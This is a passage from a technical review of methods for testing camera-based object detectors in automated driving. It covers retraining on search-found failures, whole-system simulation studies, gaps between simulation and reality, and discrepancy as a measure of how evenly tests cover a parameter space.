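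A picture counted as a failure if the detector's precision or recall on it was below 0.75. Each picture contained at most three cars, so missing even one always made it a failure. One false alarm did too, unless the detector correctly found three cars.

The researchers collected 1,500 failures with each of four methods: uniform random sampling, the Halton sequence, cross-entropy, and random sampling in which failures had to be at least 0.5 apart in the modification space. They added half of each set to the training pictures and kept the other half for testing. For comparison, they also retrained the detector with ordinary augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing training pictures. The table averages the published results over five test sets, one from each method and one mixed.

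| Training pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0% | 71.7% |
| With ordinary augmentation | 64.9% | 76.2% |
| With failures from random sampling | 74.5% | 86.3% |
| With failures from Halton | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| With failures from cross-entropy | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| With failures at least 0.5 apart | 75.0% | 86.0% |

Training on the failures found by searching improved the detector much more than ordinary augmentation did. Of the search methods, only cross-entropy clearly differed from the rest, and its gain in recall was much smaller. The paper reports an average gain in recall of 14.57 percentage points for the Halton sequence, its preferred method, but the published results average 13.3, slightly less than for plain random sampling.

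The original detector scores low partly because the test set contains only pictures it got wrong. The study also lacks a control detector retrained on 750 new pictures chosen regardless of whether the original detector failed on them. Some of the gain may come simply from more varied roads and cars in the training set.

Guidance from the error table reduced the number of added images needed. With 250 added images, the detector reached 74.9% precision and 86.6% recall on the failures from random sampling, close to the 76.3% and 86.7% it reached with 750.

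The researchers repeated the cycle of searching and retraining. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They regard the increasing search time as an informal sign of growing assurance, but it also depends on the search method, which was plain random sampling. The detector tested in the third search had 99.0% precision and 99.4% recall on the original test set, but only 53.1% and 70.2% on the new failures found in that search.

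After engineers retrain a detector on a picture it got wrong, a correct answer on that picture no longer shows that the detector has improved in general. The half of the failures they hold back is better evidence, but it comes from the same search and may contain near copies of the training pictures, such as the same car moved slightly to the left. It also consists of pictures the old detector got wrong, so it may not reveal new weaknesses that retraining creates. If the engineers use the held-back pictures to choose between several retrained versions, as Dreossi and colleagues did in each cycle, the chosen version's score on them will tend to be too high. An independent check needs a new search on the final detector or a test set not used for training or selection.

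## Checking whether a detector failure causes a collision

In the last step of the method, engineers put each image the detector gets wrong back into a simulation of the complete vehicle to see whether the car crashes. Other researchers skip the search for detector failures and look for collisions in complete-vehicle simulations from the start.

### From a picture back to a driving situation

In the Simulink study, Dreossi and colleagues get the starting distance from a failing picture by applying their hand-made distance scale in reverse. They note that a simulator or image renderer can provide this link automatically. The car model takes only speed, distance and pictures as inputs, so the other two coordinates, lateral position and brightness, affect a run only through the network's output.

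A still image is consistent with any car speed, so the researchers choose a speed at which a detection error could affect whether the car collides. The falsifier then runs the car model with the real network.

### Collisions and benign errors in the Simulink model

The table lists six combinations of speed and distance that the researchers tested with AlexNet. They call a detector error benign if the car still meets its requirement, which here is to avoid touching the obstacle.

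| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | Collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | Collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | Benign |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | Benign |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | Benign |

In the benign cases, the car stayed more than 7 m away from the obstacle. The negative values are nearly equal, although the starting speeds range from 25 to 31 mph. In all three of these cases, a car that never braked would be that far past the obstacle after 5.7 to 5.8 seconds. The values may therefore depend more on when the simulation ended than on how hard the car hit the obstacle. The six cases are examples and do not show what share of AlexNet's errors is harmful.

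The researchers checked whether the network's error caused a collision by changing the picture while keeping the speed and distance the same. At 27 mph and 45 m, they moved the obstacle from the middle of the road to the right, where AlexNet recognised it, and the robustness value rose from −23.86 to 9.09. At 31 mph and 56 m, moving the obstacle to the left raised it from −24.38 to 12.41. The car model has no lateral position, so only the network's output can explain the difference.

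An error can be harmless because the rest of the car compensates for it or because the network's later classifications are correct in time. Inception-v3's isolated failure at 4.88 m has no effect because the controller doesn't use the classifier's output at that range. An engineer can dismiss this error from the distance alone, without running a simulation.

The car crashed from this distance even at 4 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in 0.4 m, so the crash points to a weakness in the simulated braking system, which training Inception-v3 on more images would not fix.

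The same failure could be dangerous in a car without radar, so engineers who change the sensors need to recheck failures they had dismissed.

### One picture and an approach of many frames

The Simulink results list one image for each run, but a real camera takes many during an approach. At 25 mph and 30 images a second, the car moves 37 cm between images. The camera takes about 27 images as the distance to the obstacle falls from 40 m to 30 m, where the radar first detects it. Using the network's output for the first image throughout the approach assumes that the network keeps making the same mistake, while using it for only one image assumes that the network recovers immediately.

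Engineers can avoid both assumptions by testing the network on the pictures in between. In the desert cube, an approach is a straight line, because lateral position and brightness stay the same while the distance coordinate falls from 0.2 to 0.15. Braking changes the spacing of the pictures along this line but not the line itself. The engineers can therefore run the network once on closely spaced pictures and reuse its answers for every speed and braking strength. (This no longer works if the car steers, or if the pictures include effects of motion such as blur or camera tilt.)

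The length of a failure along the line then determines how dangerous it is. Suppose the simple braking car from the earlier sections starts at 15 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle. It needs 35.6 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle if the detector misses it continuously from 50 m to just under 35.6 m, which is about 0.07 on the distance axis. A thousand points spread evenly over the cube are about 0.1 apart in each direction, or 20 m of distance, so neighbouring test points can both fail or both succeed without showing what happens between them.

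AlexNet's failures cluster in the middle of the road, so it could plausibly miss many frames in a row there. An isolated failure surrounded by correct answers is more likely to last only a few frames. It can still cause a collision if the timing is bad, because the simple car restarts its half-second delay after every miss.

### The car that must brake for cows

The second study by Dreossi and colleagues uses Udacity's driving simulator, in which a camera on the car sends images to the network during the drive. The car follows a fixed route, and the braking system stops it when the network reports a cow.

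The network has eight layers and takes images of 128 by 128 pixels. Its validation accuracy was 95%, so it got about ten of the 200 validation images wrong. The researchers then ran "some simulations" with the additional failing images their search had found.

Most of these simulations ended in a collision. The researchers do not give the number of simulations or collisions, so "most" could mean six out of ten or 95 out of 100. They also do not explain why the other errors did not cause a collision. The network may have recognised the cow in a later frame, early enough for the car to stop.

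This study does not use the optimistic and pessimistic models. If the camera is the car's only way of detecting cows, as the description suggests, omitting them makes little difference. A network that never reports the cow would never make the car brake, so the region of uncertainty would contain every starting condition from which a perfect network could prevent a collision.

### Searching the whole system at once

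Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, contrast their approach with this one. Instead of using still pictures to find candidates for simulation, their tool, Sim-ATAV, runs the camera, detector, controller and vehicle together in every test. It works in three steps:

1. Choose a covering array, a short list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two parameters, or for larger groups if the engineer wants.
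2. Simulate each test and compute its robustness value.
3. Start from the most promising tests and vary the continuous parameters, such as speed and position, with simulated annealing. This search method usually moves to better settings but sometimes accepts worse ones, so that it does not get stuck.

In the 2018 experiment, a car drives between parked vehicles while a pedestrian crosses the road and then turns back. The car's only sensor is a camera, and its object detector is SqueezeDet. The scenario has 16 parameters, including the vehicles' colours and models, the pedestrian's clothes and whether there is fog. Even with four values for each continuous parameter, there are about 31 billion combinations. A set of 47 tests covers all 2,562 pairs of parameter values.

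Collisions were easy to find with this simple controller, so the researchers looked for borderline cases, with robustness values close to zero. They compared three strategies in 20 trials of 200 simulations each. The covering array with simulated annealing found values closest to zero on average, followed by the array with random search, then random search alone.

The same kind of detector error can be harmless or harmful. In one test, the detector missed a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it. The search then changed the positions and the pedestrian's walking speed, keeping the colours and models the same, and found a run in which the detector missed the white vehicle again and the car hit it from behind.

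In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues added radar, lidar and more requirements. In their first scenario, a pedestrian walks out from between parked cars, and the car again uses only its camera. They ran 195 tests from a covering array, then up to 300 more simulations for each of three requirements.

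| Requirement | Violations in the 195 initial tests | Further violations in up to 300 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| The car must not hit anything | 67 | 5 |
| The detector must report a visible object within a set time | 65 | 8 |
| A collision must not follow shortly after a detection or position error | 67 | 12 |

For the first requirement, the second stage found five new collisions from only seven safe tests, so it is less inefficient than it looks. About a third of the initial tests failed, a high share that reflects a deliberately difficult scenario. The car travels at up to 30 m/s, and its time to collision is 1.4 seconds when the pedestrian is directly in front of it. At 30 m/s, the car is then 42 m away but would need 56 m to stop, even with strong braking at 8 m/s². Some of the collisions may therefore have been unavoidable even with a perfect detector, unless the pedestrian moved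 out of the way in time.

The third requirement is meant to separate these cases from collisions that involve the detector. Tuncali and colleagues point out that meeting this requirement shows only a correlation, because an error just before a crash may not have caused it. The changed pictures in the Simulink study are stronger evidence of a cause, since correct detector output at the same speed and distance prevented the collision.

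### Fixed scenarios for SMIRK

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that researchers built as an open example. In *SMIRK*, Socha, Borg and Henriksson describe its main parts as a radar, a single camera, the detector YOLOv5 and an anomaly detector, all running in the simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC. The system tests in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) also simulate the whole system, but they use scenarios that engineers wrote in advance instead of searching for failures.

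In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK detected the pedestrian in the first possible frame once the time to collision was 4 seconds or less, and it started to brake. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian starts 20 m away and runs towards the car, which is travelling at 16 m/s, so without braking they would collide in less than 1.25 seconds. SMIRK barely reduced the car's speed in this scenario. In the other, the pedestrian starts only 15 m away, and SMIRK reduced the car's speed considerably.

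Detection came as early as possible, so a better detector would not have prevented either collision. In the split method, both situations would fall outside the region of uncertainty because the car crashes even with perfect perception.

SMIRK also passed 13 scenarios without pedestrians and 38 randomly varied ones. In some scenarios, simple geometric shapes were on a collision course with the car. The safety mechanism that includes the anomaly detector rejected all these shapes, so the car never braked for one. If YOLOv5 mistakes such a shape for a pedestrian, a test of YOLOv5 alone would count an error that is harmless in the complete system. The 25 pedestrian scenarios contain no late detections, so they do not show how well SMIRK handles missed frames. A search for scenarios that delay detection could show this.

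### Tracing failures to their causes in TaxiNet

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline. As in Chakraborty and Bansal's taxiing example, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from wing-camera images, and a simple controller steers. Boeing did not tell the testers which images it had used for training, so they did not know where to look for weaknesses.

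Each test lasted 30 seconds in the flight simulator X-Plane. The toolkit VerifAI set the aircraft's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centreline. It had to come within 1.5 m of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there. The researchers chose the starting conditions so that this was always possible.

In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. A graph of the results against each parameter showed poor performance in the early morning and near 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings. On clear afternoons, performance also varied strongly with the time of day. The researchers suspected the aircraft's shadow, which moves across the image during the afternoon. When they turned off shadows in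 the simulator, the variation disappeared.

Fremont and colleagues checked whether the network or the controller was at fault by repeating the failed runs with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time. This check uses the optimistic model from the split method, but after the search instead of before it. A whole-system search can therefore also link failures to the network, though it requires a second simulation for each failure.

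They then trained new versions of the network on the same number of images as before, taken from a wide range of conditions.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New images from random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images from Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |

The new training removed the problems with the time of day and clouds. However, the version trained on Halton samples still failed at the runway intersection, even though the overall rate had improved greatly.

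### What splitting the problem gains and loses

Splitting mainly saves time. The 195 initial tests in the 2019 Sim-ATAV study took 2 hours and 10 minutes, or 40 seconds each. At that rate, 1,000 tests would take about 11 hours. A detector usually processes a still picture in a fraction of a second, so engineers can test thousands of pictures and run the slow simulations only for those on which the detector fails. Computing the region of uncertainty also takes simulations, but these need no images or neural network.

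The region also keeps the search away from crashes that no detector could prevent. A whole-system search for low robustness values may spend much of its time on such crashes, because a fast car close to an obstacle gets a low value whatever its detector reports. Fremont and colleagues avoided this by limiting the starting conditions, while Tuncali and colleagues did so by adding a requirement that refers to detector errors.

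The main drawback of testing with still pictures is that it can miss failures that develop over time. In one of the 2019 scenarios, two cars turn left at an intersection, and the requirement forbids unnecessary or repeated braking. After 232 simulations, Sim-ATAV found a run in which the car released its brakes three times in 0.4 seconds, a failure that can't be seen in any single picture. In another scenario, the car misjudged the position of an oncoming vehicle, failed to predict its path and braked too late. Sim-ATAV found this case in 58 simulations.

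A small box error that the first stage counts as correct can also cause a large error in estimated speed. Suppose a camera takes 30 pictures a second and a controller estimates distance from the width of a car in the picture. At 40 m, the car ahead is 39 pixels wide. If the detector's box is one pixel too wide, the intersection over union is still about 0.97, but the controller calculates a distance of 39 m. In the next frame, the true distance is 39.5 m and the box is exactly right. A controller that compares only these two frames would calculate that the car ahead is moving away at 15 m/s, when the gap is actually closing at that speed. Averaging over more frames reduces this problem, but a search that keeps only pictures with badly placed boxes would never test for it.

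Splitting also requires a clear boundary between the detector and the controller. In *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022) test a driving agent whose network predicts a steering angle directly from camera images. The network outputs no list of detected objects that could be replaced with correct or incorrect ones, so they generate roads and measure how far the complete simulated car strays from its lane.

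None of these studies runs both a split search and a whole-system search on the same car with the same computing time, so they do not show how many simulations splitting saves or how many failures it misses. Comparing collision counts between the Simulink study and the Sim-ATAV studies does not show this either, because the cars, detectors and scenarios differ.

Two studies of steering networks compare offline testing, which runs a network on a fixed set of images, with online testing, in which the network steers a simulated car. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two methods disagreed in many scenarios, and that offline testing always gave the more favorable result when they did. Small steering errors looked acceptable on single images but built up until the car left its lane.

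*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) likewise found many safety violations online that offline testing had missed, but large offline errors always led to severe violations online. The researchers could not identify situations in which offline testing was accurate enough to replace some of the online tests.

These results do not carry over directly to emergency braking. A steering network affects the car in every frame, whereas in emergency braking a radar can make even a complete camera failure harmless, as in the benign Simulink cases. The split method also simulates the pictures that fail, which offline testing alone does not do. However, its first stage may still discard pictures with small errors before anyone simulates them, so that risk does carry over. Engineers could measure it by running the complete simulation on a random sample of situations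 in which every still picture passed, and counting the collisions that a perfect detector would have prevented as ones the split search missed.

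## Whether failures in simulation occur on the road

A collision found in simulation proves something about the simulated car, and the real car may behave differently. The difference can mislead engineers in two ways. A false failure is a simulated crash that would not happen in reality, so engineers waste time on a problem the car does not have. A hidden failure is a real crash that the simulation shows as a safe run. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call these results "false alarms" and "false confidence". (These are not the same as a detector's false alarms.)

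### Images, motion and scenes

A rendered picture differs from a camera's picture in its noise, textures and light. This image gap can cause failures in simulation that would not occur on the road, and it can hide failures that would. A network may miss a rendered car because its paint looks artificial, although it would recognise a real one. It may also recognise a car in a clean, sharp rendering that it would miss in a blurred photograph.

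The motion gap is the difference between how the simulated vehicle and the real one move. It can also create false failures or hide real ones. Suppose the simple braking car from the earlier sections travels at 15 m/s with a camera that is always right. In the simulation it brakes at 4 m/s² and needs 35.6 m to stop. If the real car brakes at 5 m/s², it needs only 30 m, so a simulated crash from 33 m is a false failure. If a wet road limits the real car to 3 m/s², it needs 45 m, so from 40 m it crashes at about 12 mph, while the simulated car stops safely.

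The scene gap produces a different kind of false failure, a crash in a simulated scene that never occurs on a road. A track test can't expose this gap because the testers stage the scene themselves, and the real car might well crash in it. Hidden failures come from the opposite mismatch, when real roads contain scenes that the generator cannot produce, such as the low sun missing from the desert pictures.

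### Measuring the gaps with a small car

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced parts of a simulation with real parts to find out which differences between simulation and reality change the outcome. They used a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles, and digital copies of the car and tracks. They tested two driving systems: a network that turns camera images directly into driving commands, and a system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them.

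Each system drove under up to four conditions. The first column of results in the table is for a full simulation, and the last is for the real car with its real sensors. The columns between them are for the real car with simulated sensor data and for the real car with real sensor data into which a program had inserted virtual objects. Each number is a count of the runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

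| Driving system and track | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects in real data | Real car, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor and planner, same track | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

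The first row shows false failures. They remained when the real car's motion was used but disappeared with real images, so the simulated images were the likely cause. The network was trained on real pictures of this room, which may be why it performed poorly on simulated ones. In the other two rows, the simulation missed real failures. The same camera network therefore looked too dangerous in one simulation and too safe in another, so no single correction factor could fix both results.

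To confirm the cause of the failures with the planner, the researchers gave it the obstacles' true positions. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the failures had come from perception. The typical distance between the simulated and real paths also fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m.

The motion gap was still considerable in other tests. With the same steering commands, the simulated car's left-turn radius was 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m. In right turns the difference was only 0.16 m, perhaps because the real car steers unevenly. The braking results are harder to interpret because the simulated car stopped in a slightly shorter distance but also approached about a third more slowly.

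The samples are small, and the researchers repeated the real runs until at least four had succeeded, so "4 of 8" is not a precise failure rate. The car moved at well under 1 m/s in the motion tests and never had to make an emergency stop from road speed. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their survey that physical tests on scaled-down vehicles alone do not show how a full-size car would behave.

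### From 1,294 simulations to 23 track runs

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated tests with real ones using a full-size car. They built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, from laser scans and photographs. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian starts (after 7 to 15 seconds), how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and how long the hesitation lasts (1 to 3 seconds).

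The toolkit VerifAI generated 1,294 tests. The car's centre was required to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian's, and about 2% of the tests violated this requirement. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so a violation from the front is a collision or close to one, but a violation from the side may leave more room.

Fremont and colleagues plotted the simulation results and chose seven tests for the track. Two were unsafe in simulation. Three were safe but had parameters close to those of unsafe tests, and the last two were safe, as were all the tests with similar parameters. They left out another group of unsafe tests, with long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road, and a person started the motor when a countdown ended.

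| Tests chosen from simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Closest distance on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 unsafe | 1.91 and 2.23 m | 8 | 5 | 1.58 to 6.19 m |
| 3 safe, near unsafe ones | 4.05 to 5.85 m | 10 | 1 | 1.94 to 14.38 m |
| 2 safe, with safe neighbours | 5.45 and 5.95 m | 5 | 0 | 2.79 to 9.00 m |

The track runs reproduced 62.5% of the unsafe outcomes, including one actual collision, and 93.3% of the safe ones. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 24% to 91% and 68% to almost 100%, even if the runs were independent. The high figure for safe outcomes is also weak evidence that the simulation predicts safety. Unsafe outcomes were rare in simulation, and if they are also rare on the track, most runs will be safe whatever the simulation predicts. Comparing the two groups is more informative. Tests that were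 unsafe in simulation were unsafe on the track about nine times as often as the others.

The one hidden failure came from a test in which the simulated car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian. On the track, the distance fell to 1.94 m. Judged by simulated distance alone, this test looked safer than one of the two tests with safe neighbours. But its parameters were close to those of unsafe tests, so small errors in timing the dummy could make a run unsafe.

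Some of the difference came from the track equipment, so the researchers measured what happened in four track runs and simulated each of them again five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation between two runs in position or timing. The simulated and real runs differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds. A proven upper limit on this deviation would let engineers transfer a safety guarantee from simulation to the track, but only for runs that are safe by more than that limit. None of the five safe tests had cleared the requirement by more than 3.45 m in simulation. Repeated simulations of the same test also differed from each other, by about 1 to 4, because the driving software did not behave identically each time.

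The researchers attribute four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would go, and one to perception. In the perception case, which was the collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The software detected obstacles with lidar, so the study does not show whether failures on rendered camera images also occur on real ones.

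### Stop signs at 10 and 25 mph

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues ran five object detectors on camera images of a car approaching a stop sign and averaged the detectors' confidence that the sign was there. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of the sign, and then stay at or above that level.

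In the CARLA simulator, the car drove at 30 mph and needed about 25.6 m to stop. The researchers varied clouds, rain, fog and the position of the sun, and partly hid the sign behind objects such as an ambulance or a tree. They simulated 972 combinations, then 1,056 others that were more severe or more finely graded. Fog and a low sun reduced performance most. With an ambulance partly in front of the sign, the average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance even in clear weather, and it passed 0.75 only at about 14 m.

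In the real runs, a driver approached a stop sign in a test car while a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, the average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 m from the sign. It dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m, then recovered at about 7 m, just before the car reached its stopping distance of 6 m. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was within its stopping distance of about 19 m, and the average passed 0.75 only at about 13 m.

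Both patterns, a sudden loss of confidence and a late detection, had also appeared in simulation. This supports the claim that such failures are not just products of rendering. It doesn't confirm the simulated failure rates or the finding about fog and low sun, because the real runs tested neither. Vassilev and colleagues call the agreement qualitative. They report one run at each speed, so the difference between the two runs could also come from the light or from where the person stood. The detectors were trained on general photographs rather than driving data, and their output did not control the brakes.

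The researchers also note that CARLA simplifies weather effects and omits the motion blur of a real camera, so its images stay fairly sharp at high speed. Tests in CARLA could therefore miss detection failures at the speeds where emergency braking most depends on early detection.

### Finding the same scene in recorded data

Track tests are slow. In the 2020 study, about eight people spent half a day setting up the scenario and another half day on around 25 runs. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching existing recordings instead. An engineer writes a program in Scenic, the scene-description language, describing the scenario in which the detector failed in simulation. An algorithm retrieves the recordings that match the program, and the engineer runs the detector on their real images.

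The algorithm does not look at the images. It reads their labels, which give each object's type, position and lane at every moment, together with what the object is doing, such as following its lane or turning left. A recording matches if its opening scene is one that the program could generate, and if every object named in the program then behaves as the program allows for a chosen number of time steps. The search works as follows:

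1. Translate each object's behaviour in the program into a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them.
2. Assign a labelled object of the right type to each object in the program.
3. Choose a stretch of the recording and check its opening scene.
4. Go through the stretch step by step. Work out which actions the program allows at the current positions, and keep only those that agree with the labels. If an object has none left, reject the stretch.
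5. Try the remaining stretches and then the remaining assignments, until one matches or none are left.

In the researchers' example, the program describes a car that follows its lane and changes lanes to avoid a stationary car ahead. The moving car may change lanes once the gap is below a threshold, which the program picks at random between 1 and 15 m. In the recording, one car stands still while another approaches from 20 m and begins to change lanes at 10 m. The algorithm first matches the stationary car in the recording to the moving car in the program, and rejects this assignment. The reverse assignment works, because the program allows only lane following at 20 m and allows both actions at 10 m. If the car had begun to change lanes at 20 m, the recording would not match the program.

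Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm reports a match exactly when the labels match the program for the chosen duration. The proof assumes that the translation into state machines is correct. It covers a restricted part of Scenic in which behaviour depends only on the current situation, and it does not show that the labels themselves are correct.

The experiment used 20 videos from nuScenes, a public collection of labelled driving recordings, with five 20-second videos for each of four driving scenarios. The algorithm classified 80% of the videos correctly, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 45% for Claude 3.5, two general AI models from 2024 that received the videos and a written description. The algorithm's mistakes came from wrong labels that a separate network had given to the vehicles' actions. In one video, this network changed a car's label from a left turn to a right turn while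 the car was turning left.

The algorithm took 0.06 seconds on average. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the recording, but much faster with the number of objects. A program with eight objects can require 40,320 assignments, and the search exceeded its 10-second limit.

Kim and colleagues tested only the retrieval of matching videos. They did not run a detector on those videos, so their experiments do not show how many simulated failures would recur on real images. If a detector missed the obstacle in a matching video, rendering could not be the cause. If it found the obstacle, the simulated failure might be false, or the video might differ in some way that the labels omit, because the matching uses only properties that the program and the labels share. For example, if a failure depends on a dark image with a car 40 m ahead, the search would also return bright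 images unless the labels included brightness. The recorded car can't respond to the detector, so running a detector on the videos could confirm a missed detection but not the collision that follows.

If the search finds no match, the scene is probably absent from the data, although a wrong label can also prevent a match. The scene could still occur on the road. The researchers chose their videos from a set of 400, about 2.2 hours of driving in total. A scene that occurs at random once every ten hours on average would have an 80% chance of not appearing in that set. If the detector was trained on the same data, the lack of a match could even make the simulated failure more credible, since the detector had no examples of the scene to learn from.

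### Validating the simulator itself

The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 105 address perception, and 56 concern cameras alone. While 94% of the 235 studies report some kind of validation or measurement, only 61, about a quarter, use measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes.

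A study may therefore show that its pictures resemble photographs without showing that a car would pass or fail the same tests with both. The survey warns against inferring from the resemblance that the test results would match. Even the 61 broader studies may not show which differences change a test's result.

This matters especially for learned world models, neural networks that predict the next camera images from earlier images and the car's actions. Their pictures can look like real recordings, but they are still synthetic, and no explicit three-dimensional scene guarantees that an obstacle stays in place. If the obstacle fades from the video at 40 m, the picture no longer matches its label. Before relying on such a simulator for emergency braking, engineers would need to compare it with real drives that it did not learn from, and check several things:

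- Braking changes the distance to the obstacle as it does in the real car.
- The obstacle keeps its position, size and type from frame to frame.
- The detector misses the obstacle in the same situations, and for about as many frames in a row, as it does on real images.
- Complete runs end the same way, in collisions and near misses as well as ordinary safe stops.

A model can meet the first two conditions and still fail the third, for example by producing pictures that are too clear. The comparison must also cover the speeds and distances used in the tests. Agreement in slow city traffic is weak evidence of agreement when a vehicle approaches a stationary car 50 m ahead at 40 mph. Engineers can avoid generating pictures by using a perception error model, which gives the probability of a detector error directly, but they need real data to estimate that probability.

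### When a simulated result is evidence about a real car

A simulated collision is good evidence about a real car if the scene can occur on a road, the detector makes the same error on real images for long enough to matter, and the collision does not depend on small inaccuracies in the simulated motion. Recordings can help show that the first two conditions hold. Engineers can test the third by varying the simulation's vehicle model and checking whether the collision still occurs.

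Suppose the simple braking car's camera misses an obstacle, which the radar then detects at 30 m. At 15 m/s, the simulated car needs 35.6 m to stop and crashes, but with brakes that reach 5 m/s² it would need 30 m and only just avoid the crash. At 16 m/s, it needs 40 m with the original brakes and 33.6 m with the stronger ones, so it crashes either way. The failure at 16 m/s is stronger evidence of a failure on the road, because it would still occur if the real brakes were 25% stronger than the simulated ones.

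Reproducing a simulated failure once in reality is enough to confirm that it exists. A simulated pass is used to support a much broader claim, that the real car is safe in this situation and usually in similar ones that nobody simulated. That claim can fail if the simulation is easier than reality in even one way, such as sharper images, stronger brakes or no low sun. A pass therefore needs a safety margin larger than the simulator's measured error, and evidence that the simulator rarely misses real failures.

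To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of simulated passes turn into real failures, testers would need about 300 real runs of randomly chosen passes without a single failure. The 2020 track study included 15 real runs of simulated passes, which were not randomly chosen, and one of the runs failed. At the study's pace of about 25 runs in half a day, 300 runs would take six full days for this one intersection and one hesitating pedestrian.

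## What coverage of the test space establishes

Suppose a detector passes 1,000 tests spread evenly over a modification space. An engineer may want to conclude that it is safe everywhere in that space, including at the points nobody tested. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The space contains every factor that affects the detector's result.
2. The tests leave no large gap in the space.
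3. The detector's result changes little between neighbouring tests.
4. The simulation matches the road closely enough.

If any of these is false, the tests do not support the conclusion, although the detector may still be safe. A test space can leave out a factor, such as the low sun missing from the desert pictures, and a simulation can differ from the road. Even with a complete space and an accurate simulation, the engineer has to show that the gaps between tests are small and that the detector does not fail inside them. Showing that the gaps are small is easier, because the engineer knows where every test is.

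### Discrepancy

Dreossi and colleagues measure gaps with discrepancy, for a space in which every parameter runs from 0 to 1. Take any box J whose sides are parallel to the axes. With m tests, the mismatch for that box is

| (number of tests in J) / m − volume of J |

The discrepancy D is the largest difference, over all possible boxes in the test space, between the fraction of tests in a box and the fraction of the space's volume it occupies. If D is close to 0, these two fractions are roughly equal for every box.

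In an example with one parameter, the distance to a car ahead ranges from 30 to 60 m, and three tests place the car at 37.5, 45 and 52.5 m. These distances are the first three points of the Halton sequence in base 2, scaled to that range. In one dimension, a box is an interval within the range.

| Stretch | Share of the tests | Share of the range | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m to just under 37.5 m | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
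| 37.5 to 45 m | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 37.5 to 52.5 m | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 to 52.5 m | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

No other stretch has a larger mismatch than 0.50, so D is 0.50.

Mathematicians usually define the star discrepancy using only boxes with one corner at the origin. Here those are the stretches that start at 30 m, and the star discrepancy is 0.25. The 2017 testing paper uses the name "star-discrepancy" for the maximum over all boxes. In n dimensions, D can be up to 2ⁿ times the usual star discrepancy. That is a factor of 8 in three dimensions and 16,384 in 14, so anyone who relies on a published value needs to know which definition it uses.

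### What a low discrepancy guarantees

If a set of tests has discrepancy D, every axis-aligned box with a volume greater than D contains at least one test. An empty box's share of the tests is 0, so the mismatch between that share and the box's volume equals the volume. No mismatch is greater than D, so an empty box has a volume of at most D.

In the example, this guarantees a test in every stretch longer than 15 m, but every stretch longer than 7.5 m actually contains one. The guarantee is loose because both gaps between tests and clusters of tests raise D.

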